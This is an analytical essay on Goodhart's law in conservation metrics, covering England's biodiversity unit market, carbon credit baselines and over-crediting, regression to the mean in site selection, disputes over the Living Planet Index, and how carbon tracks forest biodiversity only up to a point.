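# Goodhart failures in carbon and biodiversity metrics, and what an AI ecosystem optimizer would inherit

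## What Goodhart's law says, and four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its connection with what it stood for once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart first made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. Conservation relies heavily on such measures because nobody can count every organism in a landscape or follow every tonne of carbon. Governments, charities and markets instead use measures such as hectares protected, tonnes credited or habitat scores. These measures are proxies, or metrics, and what a programme is meant to achieve is its goal.

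England's statutory biodiversity metric is a useful first case because the law attaches money to it and ecologists have checked it against actual wildlife. Since early 2024, developers seeking planning permission have had to show a gain of at least 10% in "biodiversity units", on the building site or elsewhere, and secure it for 30 years. A surveyor calculates the units by multiplying four numbers: the habitat's area in hectares, its distinctiveness (2 for low, 8 for very high), its condition (1 for poor, 3 for good) and a weighting for local priorities. With a local weighting of 1, a hectare of modified grassland in poor condition is worth 2 units, a hectare of neutral grassland in good condition is worth 12, and a hectare with the highest scores is worth 24. The goal is to halt the decline of species by 2030.

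*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared the metric's units with species records from 24 long-monitored sites. Units rose weakly with three of four plant measures, and each extra unit per hectare came with about 1% more plant species. A parcel that goes from 10 units to 11, which satisfies the law, might therefore be expected to hold around a tenth of a species more in a typical survey plot. None of the ten bird and butterfly measures showed a significant relationship with units. This null result deserves some caution because only eight sites had bird data and 13 had butterfly data, and the bird trends mostly pointed in the expected direction.

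Nobody had managed those sites to raise their unit scores, so the study describes a loose proxy before anyone optimizes for it. That optimization began with a market in which landowners create or improve habitat and sell the units to developers who cannot make the gain on their own land. *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* (Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) covers the market's first 16 months, which included 84 projects and about 2,800 hectares. A single habitat type, "other neutral grassland", made up 44% of what landowners planned to deliver. This grassland is common and widespread. It and mixed scrub earn the most units per hectare on former cropland, because the rules give fewer units for new habitat that is difficult or slow to establish. The net increase in wetland across the whole market was about one hectare. These results are early, since developers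 had bought only about 2% of the registered area by then, and the grassland does have value because it fills a gap in what protected areas cover. But many of the species England uses to judge its progress live in woodland.

### Offsets, credits and baselines

Those landowners are selling biodiversity offsets, which are habitat created or improved in one place to make up for damage in another. Marshall and colleagues explain that, unlike looser kinds of compensation, an offset must use the same metric for both the loss and the gain, even where the two habitats are different. At least 37 countries require offsets and another 64 allow voluntary ones. If the metric overstates the gain, each exchange leaves wildlife worse off while the accounts show an improvement.

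A carbon credit applies the same idea to the atmosphere. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, gives the usual definition in ICVCM's *Definitions* (2024): a tradeable instrument that represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A buyer can retire the credit and claim the tonne against its own emissions. For the new carbon market under the Paris Agreement, UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 mechanism terms* (2026) writes out the calculation:

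emission reduction = baseline emissions − emissions with the project − leakage

Leakage is the emissions a project shifts elsewhere, for instance when a protected forest stops supplying timber and loggers cut more in the next district to meet the demand. Field crews and satellites can measure emissions inside the project and can at least look for leakage. But the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe.

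Suppose a forest project's baseline predicts that clearing will release 100,000 tonnes during the crediting period (the years for which the project can earn credits). Monitors then record 20,000 tonnes, plus 10,000 from leakage, so the project earns 70,000 credits. Now suppose that clearing would have released only 50,000 tonnes without the project. The true benefit was 20,000 tonnes, and the over-crediting ratio (credited benefit divided by the benefit that independent evaluation supports) is 3.5. Measuring the forest perfectly would not have exposed the error, because the error is in the baseline. Much therefore depends on whether the baseline is set ex ante, from a forecast before the crediting period, or ex post, from what happened in comparable places during it.

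Additionality means that a programme should get credit only for what it caused. Offset Guide, an explainer on carbon credits, treats it as a yes-or-no property, where a project is additional if it would not have gone ahead without revenue from credits. The UNFCCC also requires the project to go beyond legal requirements and avoid locking in high-emission technology. For judging a metric, it is more useful to treat additionality as an amount, the part of the outcome that would not have happened otherwise. The forest project above passes the yes-or-no test because it saved 20,000 tonnes, but it also sells 50,000 credits that represent no savings.

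Biodiversity schemes need a counterfactual just as much, though they are less explicit about it. In England, "baseline" means the units on a site before work starts, which assumes that the site would otherwise have stayed the same. For protected areas, *The mismeasure of conservation*, by Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, defines impact as the loss avoided plus the recovery promoted, relative to what would have happened without protection. It found that the targets under negotiation for the world's current biodiversity agreement relied overwhelmingly on measures that give decision-makers no information about impact.

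### From a remark about money to four mechanisms

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property crash would explain some of this, though Goodhart recalled in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as a joke, based on some observation and no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

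Goodhart's own explanation of his law is mostly about behaviour. People subject to a target change what they do to meet it. The popular version omits that the authorities who set the target also want to announce success, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. A proxy can also diverge from its goal for many reasons besides behaviour. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treated them more formally. Manheim and Garrabrant had AI partly in mind because, they argued, the damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

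In their set-up, a system can be in various states s. Each state has a true value G(s), which the regulator cares about but cannot see, and a visible score M(s). The regulator accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c, for some threshold c. In conservation, a state might be a candidate site and c the score it needs to get funding. Raising c increases optimization pressure, the general term for how hard someone pushes on a proxy. So does searching more options or letting more money depend on the score. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate that England's market in biodiversity units is worth £135 million to £274 million a year.

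A hypothetical agency can illustrate all four failures. It wants forest birds to persist (G) and scores sites by the tree cover visible in satellite images (M).

**Regressional failure.** The model is M = G + noise. Some sites score highly because they are good and others because of favourable errors, so a group the agency selects for high scores will be worse than its scores indicate. If true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, a site's expected advantage over the average is its apparent advantage multiplied by var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, a site that looks 40 points better than average should be expected to be only 20 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as the most basic of the four, and as unavoidable because no proxy is exact. The agency should still take the top-scoring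 sites if it has nothing else to go on, but it should expect them to be less good than they look.

**Extremal failure.** The relationship between M and G changes once M gets large enough. A simple model is G = M + x up to some point a, and G = M + y beyond it. For example, ecologists may have worked out the link between tree cover and birds in landscapes with 10% to 60% cover, while the agency now funds sites at 95%, which have lost the glades and edges that many species need. Sometimes the instrument causes the failure; Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In other cases an analyst has fitted a simple formula to a narrow range of data, and terms too small to notice within that range dominate outside it.

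**Causal failure.** The agency stops choosing among existing forests and starts planting. Rows of a single fast-growing conifer raise tree cover within a few years, but the birds had relied on old trunks, dead wood and a mixture of species, which were correlated with tree cover in the original survey. In the simplest model, the regulator sets M directly and G doesn't change, like a teacher who wants pupils to learn more and rewrites their grades. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams to show the different places where an intervention can cut the link. The intervention itself breaks the relationship, so this failure can occur without any measurement error and even if the regulator understood the original relationship correctly.

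**Adversarial failure.** The agency now pays landowners by the point, so a landowner's goal becomes the old goal plus M. The landowner looks for the cheapest way to raise M, including ways the agency never thought about, and might clear scrub full of nesting birds to make room for saplings. This category includes the cobra effect, named after a bounty on dead snakes that supposedly led people to breed them, and Campbell's law about the corruption of social indicators. An agent with its own aims can also exploit a metric without being paid, just by knowing how the regulator will use it.

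### Telling the mechanisms apart

Documented cases rarely arrive with a label, and the people who report them seldom use these four words. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Would the failure disappear if nobody but the regulator gained anything from the score? If so, it is adversarial.
2. Would it disappear if the programme picked sites that already had a high score, and did nothing to raise anyone's score? If so, it is causal.
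3. Does the proxy track the goal across the ordinary range and stop doing so outside it? That points to an extremal failure.
4. Is the shortfall about as large as measurement error alone would predict? Then it is regressional, and there may be nothing more to explain.

The mechanism behind England's grassland surplus looks causal. Noise is a poor explanation, because random error would scatter the surplus across many habitat types instead of putting 44% of the area into one. The scores are not extreme either. Good neutral grassland scores 12 units per hectare on a scale that runs to 24, well inside the range that Marshall and colleagues surveyed, although they looked at established habitat and nobody yet knows whether newly created grassland with the same score holds the same plants. A programme that bought the existing habitat with the highest scores would end up with rare habitats in good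 condition. The skew towards grassland appears only when people set out to produce units, because that is when the metric marks down habitats that are slow and difficult to create.

I suspect most ecologists would say the problem would only partly go away if landowners had nothing to gain, because a public body told to produce as many units as possible per pound would plant much the same grassland.

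The profit motive intensifies the search for cheap units, as Duffus and colleagues suggest in noting the spread of for-profit providers, but the formula is flawed no matter who exploits it. The fairest description is a causal failure with added adversarial pressure. That description is provisional because nobody has yet counted the species on the new sites, and the shortfall against the goal is still inferred from the mix of habitats.

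The apparent lack of a link between units and birds is a different problem because, if real, it existed before the market opened and no optimizer caused it. It would also mean that choosing sites by their units does next to nothing for birds, however high the threshold.

### Objections to the scheme

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the four forms often occur together, and that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because none of the earlier terms had a formal definition. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits them with separating the cases but not with fully formalizing the problem, and cites other work in which the outcome depends on how thick the tails of the goal and the error are.

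The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all. If an imperfect proxy keeps the same relationship with the goal even at the highest scores, selecting on it doesn't make it a worse measure, so no regularity has collapsed. This seems right about what Goodhart meant. The distinction matters less for carbon and biodiversity accounting, because these programmes do more than rank sites by score. They also treat the score as a quantity, and use it to let someone emit a tonne or build over a meadow. An error that would be harmless in a ranking therefore leads to extra emissions or habitat loss.

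The same post objects that "adversarial" is too broad, since it covers both an executive who inflates reported earnings and an agent who responds honestly to a badly drawn incentive. The category also refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal categories refer to statistics, so no one can show that the four are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. The post accepts that a list without that proof is probably the best anyone can do. Manheim replied, agreeing that the adversarial category was the least clear, and said that in later work he had come to see every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

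That reply suggests using "adversarial" to identify who is exploiting the metric, and "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" to describe how the link between the proxy and the goal fails. A case can then carry two labels without contradiction. A developer who picks an inflated baseline and one who waits for a lucky satellite error are both adversaries, but they exploit different weaknesses.

It matters which kind of failure a programme faces, because the remedies differ. A programme can correct for noise by shrinking high scores towards the average or by remeasuring the top scorers with an independent method. An extremal failure requires data from the extreme range, or a cap that keeps the metric out of that range. A causal failure calls for an experiment that raises the metric at some sites and not at others, to see whether the goal follows. Where other agents are responding to the score,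 the programme has to change their incentives or their options, for example by having someone other than the credit seller set the baseline. A remedy for one failure may do little about another. For example, a flat 20% deduction might be a reasonable allowance for measurement error, but the forest project with 70,000 credits and 20,000 tonnes of real benefit would still sell 56,000 credits.

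## Choosing the best-looking sites: regressional failures

A flat deduction is a poor remedy even for pure measurement error, because the expected error in a site's score grows with the score. The bell-curve model of regressional failure, M = G + error, shows how fast. In that model the best prediction of G from M is a straight line through the average site, and its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is unrelated to G, that covariance is simply var(G). Independent variances add, so the variance of M is var(G) + var(error). The slope is therefore the fraction given earlier, here called k:

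expected G given M = mean + k(M − mean), where k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

The number k is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sites. If there is no error, k is 1 and the score needs no adjustment. If error is much larger than the real differences, k is close to 0 and the best guess for every site is close to the average, whatever it scored. When k is in between, the top scorers will usually be closer to the average when remeasured, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

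The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this version and argued that decision analysts underappreciated it. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one will be too high on average. In their simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, an analyst values three options that are all truly worth zero, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85.

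The optimizer's curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move further apart. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, an analyst choosing among options whose true values are 1 apart picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At a distance of 2, those figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

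Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency is looking for the site where a project would do the most good. The true gain has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across sites, and the error in the agency's scores has a standard deviation of 4, so k = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2.

| Sites searched | Score of the best-looking site | What that site delivers | Overstatement | True gain at the best site |
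|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 16.5 |

Searching 1,000 sites instead of 10 doubles the overstatement, while the real result improves only slightly. If the agency sold its scores as credits, the over-crediting ratio would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9. The deduction needed to correct this would rise from 33% to 47%, so no single percentage suits both searches. Better measurement helps more here than a wider search, since an agency that measured only 10 sites perfectly would get 13.1, a little more than the noisy search of 1,000. The slight improvement from searching more sites also depends on the bell-curve assumption, because with heavier-tailed errors a wider search can bring no real gain.

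### Monitoring that starts at a peak

An ecologist who wants to study an animal for decades has good reason to start where it is plentiful. But animal numbers fluctuate, and a site with an unusually high number this year will probably have fewer later. The ecologist has chosen the site by its first count, which is a noisy proxy for its long-run abundance.

Fournier, White and Heard (2019), in *Site-selection bias and apparent population declines in long-term studies*, simulated this choice 10,000 times. Each simulation had 20 plots whose populations fluctuated independently around the same long-run level, so k was effectively zero and any advantage in the first year was luck. They followed either two random plots or the two plots with the most animals in the first year. The random plots showed no trend on average, but the plots with the most animals showed more declines than increases, even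 over 100 years. These false declines were steepest in short studies.

That shows how strong the bias can be, but not how common it is, because researchers seldom report how they chose their sites. Fournier and colleagues looked for signs of it in real records. If studies tend to start at peaks, dropping the first few years should make the declines gentler. Of their 966 vertebrate time series longer than 35 years, 346 showed a decline. When they removed the first ten years, the decline eased in 65% of the 346, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In 14% of them, the estimated slope changed by a factor of two or more. A smaller test on desert rodents in Arizona found similar evidence for the two species with substantial declines, but not for the two with slight declines.

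The vertebrate result has another possible explanation. About 90% of the series began in the 1960s, and if the pressure on wildlife was worst in the first decade or two, trimming would remove the steepest real losses. Fournier and colleagues know of no reason to think that pressure has eased across so many species. However, a population that crashes when it loses its habitat and then settles at a lower level would leave much the same pattern in its record. The 65% is suggestive evidence of a common bias, but it is no reason to doubt that many of the declines are real.

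The case fits the regressional category because choosing plots by a noisy count was enough to produce a false decline. Nobody gained from the decline or did anything to the animals. Ecologists had long known about the problem. A 1991 article on amphibians explained it clearly, and Fournier and colleagues found 478 later articles that cited it. Only one mentioned the warning, while 43 cited the article to support statements that amphibians were declining or that such declines were worrying.

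The reverse of this bias is a bigger risk for conservation programmes. They often start at sites where a species is doing badly, and some of those sites are only having a bad year. An agency that funds its ten worst sites can expect some recovery even if its work achieves nothing. Fournier and colleagues warn against uncritically accepting such recoveries as evidence of success. To judge its work, the agency would need to compare its sites with others that were just as poor at the start and got no help.

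The bias also affects counts of species. Mentges, Blowes and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of site-selection bias on estimates of biodiversity change*, simulated about 17,000 individuals of 100 species moving around a landscape of 400 possible survey sites. Surveying the site that started with the most species or the most individuals exaggerated losses by 300% to 400% on average. When the landscape was gaining species, the chosen site appeared to lose them. This is close to a worst case, since no real surveyor can inspect every site and pick the best. The bias also doesn't mean that ecologists should always avoid places with many animals, a rule of thumb that McClure and Rolek (2023) dispute in *Pitfalls arising from site selection bias in population monitoring defy simple heuristics*.

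### Reserves chosen from modelled maps

Planners who choose nature reserves rarely know where every species lives. They survey some places, fit a model that relates each species to climate, terrain or river flow, and use it to predict the rest. Marxan, a widely used program, then searches for the cheapest set of sites that holds a target share of every species' range. If the model wrongly predicts a species in some valley, the valley looks more valuable than it is, and Marxan is more likely to pick it.

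In *Data Acquisition for Conservation Assessments*, Hermoso, Kennard and Linke (2013) fitted a model to surveys of 498 river subcatchments in northern Australia and treated its maps of 70 freshwater fish as the truth. They then refitted the model with less data, used Marxan to choose reserves to hold 10% of each species' predicted range, and compared the occurrences predicted in each plan with those on the "true" maps. The false-positive rate in the predictions was 0.32 with surveys from 75 subcatchments and 0.09 with surveys from 423.

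Those rates describe the whole map, and the chosen reserves could well be worse. Marxan was set to meet its targets in as few places as possible, which favours places where the model predicts many species, and false presences inflate that number. The "truth" was also a model, so the rates miss any mistake it shared with the poorer models. More data did not reliably solve the problem. The larger surveys added rare species with too few records to model well, and Hermoso and colleagues concluded that the resulting errors could outweigh the benefits. They recommended spending survey money on the rare species whose maps were most uncertain.

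In *Evaluation of the ecological niche model approach in spatial conservation prioritization*, Ishihama, Takenaka and colleagues (2019) placed 1,000 virtual species across 1,000 sites, so they knew where each species truly occurred. They surveyed part of the area, chose reserves from either a model's predictions or the raw survey records, and counted the species that each reserve network contained. The best of their three modelling methods beat the raw records in only 29% of runs. The other two did so in 6.9% and 4.5%, although one of them used the same type of equation that had generated the species' preferences. Models helped most when the surveys were patchy and covered little of the area. Under those conditions, the best method beat the raw records in up to 75% of runs.

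This result measures the quality of the choice, which goes further than showing that the predictions were too optimistic. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the model-based planner used only predicted probabilities and ignored the confirmed sightings, which a sensible planner would keep. The virtual surveyors also made no mistakes, whereas real records are biased. Grand, Cummings and colleagues studied that problem with South African records of the protea family in *Biased data reduce efficiency and effectiveness of conservation reserve networks* (2007).

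Noise is probably only part of the problem in these reserves. A model can also be systematically wrong about habitats it has little data on, and averaging more surveys of the same well-studied places won't correct that. Neither Hermoso and colleagues nor Ishihama and colleagues varied the number of candidate sites, so their results cannot show whether the overstatement grows with that number, as the formula predicts.

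### Noise in the Living Planet Index

Noise can bias a measure even when no one selects on that measure, and the Living Planet Index may be an example. The Zoological Society of London manages the index with the conservation charity WWF, whose *Living Planet Report 2026* gives an average decline of 73% in monitored vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie's *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (2026) explains that this is an average of proportional changes across 35,803 populations, and does not mean that 73% of animals have gone. Of these populations, 50% were declining and 43% were increasing.

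To calculate the index, analysts turn each population's yearly change into a ratio, average the logarithms of the ratios in several stages, and multiply the resulting average ratios together year by year, starting from 1 in 1970. With logarithms, a doubling cancels a halving, but a loss of two animals outweighs a gain of two from the same starting number. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, give the example of a stable population of three. If survey error makes it seem to rise to five in one short study and fall to one in another, the two ratios average about 0.75, so the index drops by a quarter although the population hasn't changed.

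Researchers dispute whether this matters globally. In *Reply to: Capturing stochasticity properly* (2023), Buschke, Hagan and colleagues defend their 2021 analysis, which found that random fluctuations of 5% a year in otherwise stable populations would lower the index by about 5% by 2016, far too little to explain the recorded fall. The smoothing curve that the index's analysts fit to the longer series caused a larger bias. Correcting for it reduced the fall up to 2016 from 64% to about 54%.

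Talis and Lynch, in *Capturing stochasticity properly is key to understanding the nuances*, agreed about the curve but rejected the argument about noise. They argued that births and deaths scale with population size, so fluctuations are multiplicative and cancel out in the logarithms. Buschke and colleagues replied that the index falls whenever there is enough additive noise (gains and losses of equal numbers of animals), even if multiplicative noise dominates. Toszogyova and colleagues then showed that the index stays flat when populations fluctuate around a stable level. In the 2021 simulations, the populations had drifted apart until many were truly rare, so by Toszogyova and colleagues' account the index should have fallen.

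Toszogyova and colleagues still think the index exaggerates the decline, mainly because of sparse data. Leaving out populations with only two records reduced the decline by 14.3%. In the region covering Europe and northern Asia, removing four 1970s records of one viper population turned a 17% fall into a 72% rise.

The index's own scientists disagree with the critics and are keeping their method. In *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues point out that they have excluded that viper population since 2020. They also found that making all the critics' changes would discard almost 80% of the land populations from the Neotropics (Central and South America), where declines are often steep. The average loss is 2.5% to 2.8% a year whether the index starts in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000, which counts against the idea that a few bad early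 records drive it. Storch, Smyčka and Tószögyová have replied to these objections in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion*, but McRae and colleagues seem right that nobody can settle the size of the bias without knowing the true trend.

The bias comes from the arithmetic and would be the same if no one ever read the result. It is not a Goodhart failure, because nobody chose the populations, or anything else, for their value on the index. Selection may enter earlier, if ecologists began many of the underlying studies at population peaks, but that is the same monitoring problem as before.

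The Living Planet Index could produce a Goodhart failure if a funder rewarded countries for the highest national scores. Countries with few monitored populations would have the noisiest figures, so they would fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. This is plausible because the index is already a component indicator of the global biodiversity agreement, and *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* notes that the agreement's first goal refers explicitly to the abundance of wild species. Changes in the database could also be mistaken for changes in nature. The reported decline went from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in the 2024 edition, but Ritchie attributes almost none of that change to recent losses, because new data had shifted the whole trend line.

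### When noise changes the choice

In the agency's search, every site had the same amount of error and therefore the same k. Shrinking all the scores towards the mean by the same factor doesn't change their order, so the top scorer is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, makes this point using regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. Regret depends on which option is picked, not on its estimated value. Leaving the scores uncorrected therefore doesn't harm the ranking, and misleads people only once the agency reports or sells the scores as quantities.

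The argument fails when some sites have noisier scores than others. Suppose field crews have surveyed 500 of the 1,000 sites thoroughly, with an error of 1 instead of 4, so that k is 0.8 for those sites and 0.2 for the rest. The best-looking site in the poorly surveyed half will score about 23.6 and deliver about 12.7, while the best-looking site in the well-surveyed half will score about 16.8 and deliver about 15.4. An agency that ranks by raw score will almost always pick the poorly surveyed site, and would do better to ignore that half. Correcting each score by its own k would fix the choice as well as the report, provided the agency knows how noisy each score is.

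Uneven error is normal in conservation, where roads, funding and a species' rarity affect how much is known about a place. The model can also cause it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how this happens when analysts build a model to give stable predictions from limited data. The model can be badly biased for unusual cases and still have a very low average error, because those cases barely affect the average. A program that searches for the highest prediction can then find its apparent improvements among them. Landowners can make a similar selection by enrolling only where a baseline errs in their favour.

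Good performance on past data is therefore weak reassurance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. A reserve planner needs the model to be accurate at the sites the search selects, and only a fresh survey of those sites can measure that.

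## Pushing a metric beyond its tested range: extremal failures

A fresh survey is useful even when a metric has no measurement error. The metric could match the goal at every site anyone has studied and still mislead a programme that pushes it to values nobody has studied. Manheim and Garrabrant split these extremal failures into two types, model insufficiency and change in regime.

Model insufficiency occurs when a simple formula fitted to a narrow range leaves out terms that matter only outside it. In a change of regime, the formula may be exactly right within its range, but a different process takes over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the link between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind). Analysts can in principle find a missing term by collecting better data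 from the ordinary range, but they can't find a change of regime that way unless they understand the system well enough to expect one.

An invented example shows how a missing term does its damage. Suppose that a hectare of forest with carbon density c has a true benefit for wildlife of

benefit = c − c²/400

and that ecologists have surveyed only young forest, with c between 0 and 40. The squared term never exceeds 4 in that range. The best-fitting straight line, 0.67 + 0.9c, is never off by more than 0.67, which is probably less than the error in any real wildlife survey. The ecologists would reasonably conclude that each unit of carbon brings about 0.9 units of benefit.

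| Carbon density | Benefit the line predicts | True benefit | Predicted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.7 | 36 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 135.7 | 93.75 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 180.7 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 350 | 315.7 | 43.75 | 7.2 |

A manager who can raise the density to 150 gets a benefit of 93.75. A more capable manager, with more money or better technology, who raises it to 350 gets only 43.75, the same as a forest at 50. The benefit peaks at 200, and adding carbon beyond that reduces it. When all the sites had equally noisy scores, the top-scoring site was still the best choice. Here the ranking itself is wrong, and shrinking every score towards the average would not change it. Anyone who extends a past deforestation trend into the future as a baseline takes a similar risk.

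In a milder version, the benefit levels off instead of falling. If it stayed at 100 for every density above 200, the manager who went on to 350 would waste money but do no direct damage. The best evidence for tropical forests shows this kind of plateau.

### Carbon as a stand-in for forest species

Clearing or burning a tropical forest removes both carbon and species, and regrowth brings some of both back. Wildlife may also help carbon build up faster, since seed dispersal often depends on animals. Fricke, Cook-Patton and colleagues (2025) found in *Seed dispersal disruption limits tropical forest regrowth* that carbon built up four times faster in naturally regrowing areas with the least disruption to seed dispersal than in those with the most. So a funder who pays for carbon has some reason to expect wildlife to benefit too, and carbon projects that advertise such benefits rely on that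 link.

Ferreira, Lennox and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon-focused conservation may fail to protect the most biodiverse tropical forests*, tested how far up the carbon scale biodiversity remains linked to carbon. At 234 forest sites in the eastern Amazon, they estimated the carbon in living plants above ground and recorded 1,537 species of trees and other woody plants, 469 of birds and 156 of dung beetles. Some sites were secondary forest, which had grown back on abandoned farmland. The others were primary forest that had been logged, had been logged and burnt, or showed no visible disturbance.

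Ferreira and colleagues found that sites with more carbon had more species up to about 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but they found no statistical association above that level. The table gives the share of the variation in species numbers that carbon explained in each forest type, with slightly negative estimates shown as zero.

| Forest | Sites | Large-stemmed plants | Small-stemmed plants | Birds | Dung beetles |
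|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary | 59 | 85% | 71% | 45% | 30% |
| Logged and burnt | 75 | 65% | 39% | 24% | 8% |
| Logged | 70 | 35% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Undisturbed | 30 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Disturbance is the likely explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which a metric and a goal are related only because they share a cause. Among sites where that cause is the same, the metric does not help predict the goal. Degraded forests differ greatly in how much damage they have suffered and how long they have had to recover, and carbon is a good measure of these differences. A programme that picks the forests with the most carbon ends up with forests that have hardly been damaged. Their remaining differences in carbon come from other factors, such as soil or a few very large trees, which may have little to do with the number of species.

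Ferreira and colleagues then calculated what a scheme that maximized carbon would protect, compared with one that maximized species. In the most ecologically valuable forests, the carbon scheme missed up to 77% of the species the other would have protected, Deccan Herald reported. The shortfall was much smaller in secondary forest. If a fifth of the undisturbed sites could be protected, giving up 1% of the carbon would protect roughly 10% more small-stemmed plant species and 8% more large-stemmed ones.

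The shortfall is a forecast, because no real programme made these choices. The richest forests did not lose species as carbon rose. The harm would come from spending a limited budget on the wrong sites or, as Ferreira and colleagues warn, from pushing loggers out of high-carbon forest into species-rich forest with less carbon. They leave open whether the same threshold exists elsewhere in the tropics, where rainfall and soils vary more than across these sites.

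Later work suggests that the pattern is common in tropical forests but not universal. Liu, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Spatial Relationship Between Carbon Storage and Biodiversity*, collected 1,081 correlations from 30 studies. The median was 0.54 in global studies and 0.23 in local ones, and 24% of the correlations were negative. In tropical and subtropical forests, the correlation was 0.29 higher in human-dominated landscapes than in natural ones, as one would expect if disturbance creates the link. Temperate forests, grasslands and deserts showed the opposite pattern. Remote tropical forests have fewer species records, which may explain part of the tropical difference. A single study supplied 875 of the correlations. The overall findings hold without it, but the tropical figure comes from an analysis that includes it.

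In Europe, forests that hold more carbon can have fewer species. *Structural characteristics mediate forest mitigation potential against climate change and biodiversity loss* (Lunow, Burrascano and colleagues, 2026) analysed 301 plots in Germany, the Czech Republic and Italy, where living trees held between 0.5 and 362 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Plots with more carbon in living wood had fewer species of birds and understory plants, but more species of beetles that depend on dead wood. Plots with more carbon in dead wood had more species of fungi that live on it, though the typical plot had only about 3 tonnes of dead-wood carbon per hectare. The study fitted a single slope to each relationship, so its results can't show whether the decline in bird and plant species begins at some threshold or runs through the whole range.

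The relationship between biodiversity and carbon can also change with soil fertility, even when the amount of carbon stays within the tested range. *Soil fertility context shapes biodiversity–carbon associations across forest strata* (2026), a study of a subtropical limestone landscape, reports that on fertile soil, plots with more species had more carbon in their trees and less in their shrubs. On poor soil, plots with a greater variety of plant traits had less carbon in their trees and more in their shrubs. A manager who applied a rule learned on fertile plots to poor soil could therefore be misled at carbon levels that had already been tested.

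### What a carbon maximizer would grow

The Amazon sites included no plantations. A programme that pays by the tonne can create kinds of forest that a survey of natural forest did not cover, most obviously dense stands of one fast-growing species.

Plantations generally hold fewer species than natural vegetation. *Reconciling crop production, climate action and nature conservation in Europe* (2025) uses an estimate that they have 71% of its species richness, from a meta-analysis of 287 studies. On cleared land, the realistic alternative to a plantation is often natural regrowth, so that comparison is more useful here. *Stand structure and plant diversity characteristics of typical artificial forests* (2025) compared natural secondary forest in Hainan, China, with acacia, rubber and eucalyptus plantations that had been recovering naturally. All three plantations had a lower density of tree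 species than the secondary forest, but the acacia stands had a higher density of shrub species.

The closest real match for the upper end of the quadratic example is in northern Italy, where the fascist regime planted Norway spruce on a large scale in the 1930s. *Long-Term Ecological Impacts of Norway Spruce Plantations* reports that, almost a century later, plant diversity in these stands was 50.3% lower than in native forests and 74.5% lower than in grasslands. Soil animals were less affected. Organic carbon content was 25% higher because more litter fell and it rotted more slowly, so a buyer using that measure would prefer the plantation.

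Plantations may not maximize carbon. *The ecosystem service and biodiversity contributions and trade-offs of contrasting forest restoration* used 25,950 matched pairs of measurements from 53 countries and found that native forests did better than plantations on both carbon storage and biodiversity. *Tree Diversity Increases Carbon Stocks and Fluxes Above—But Not Belowground* (Schnabel, Guillemot and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a tropical planting experiment, plots with five tree species held 57% more carbon above ground after 16 years than plots with one.

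A programme that rewarded the carbon a forest eventually stores might often choose native or mixed forest, which would also be better for wildlife. Monoculture has a stronger case when the programme counts only the carbon stored in the first few decades, or when it wants the most tonnes per pound spent.

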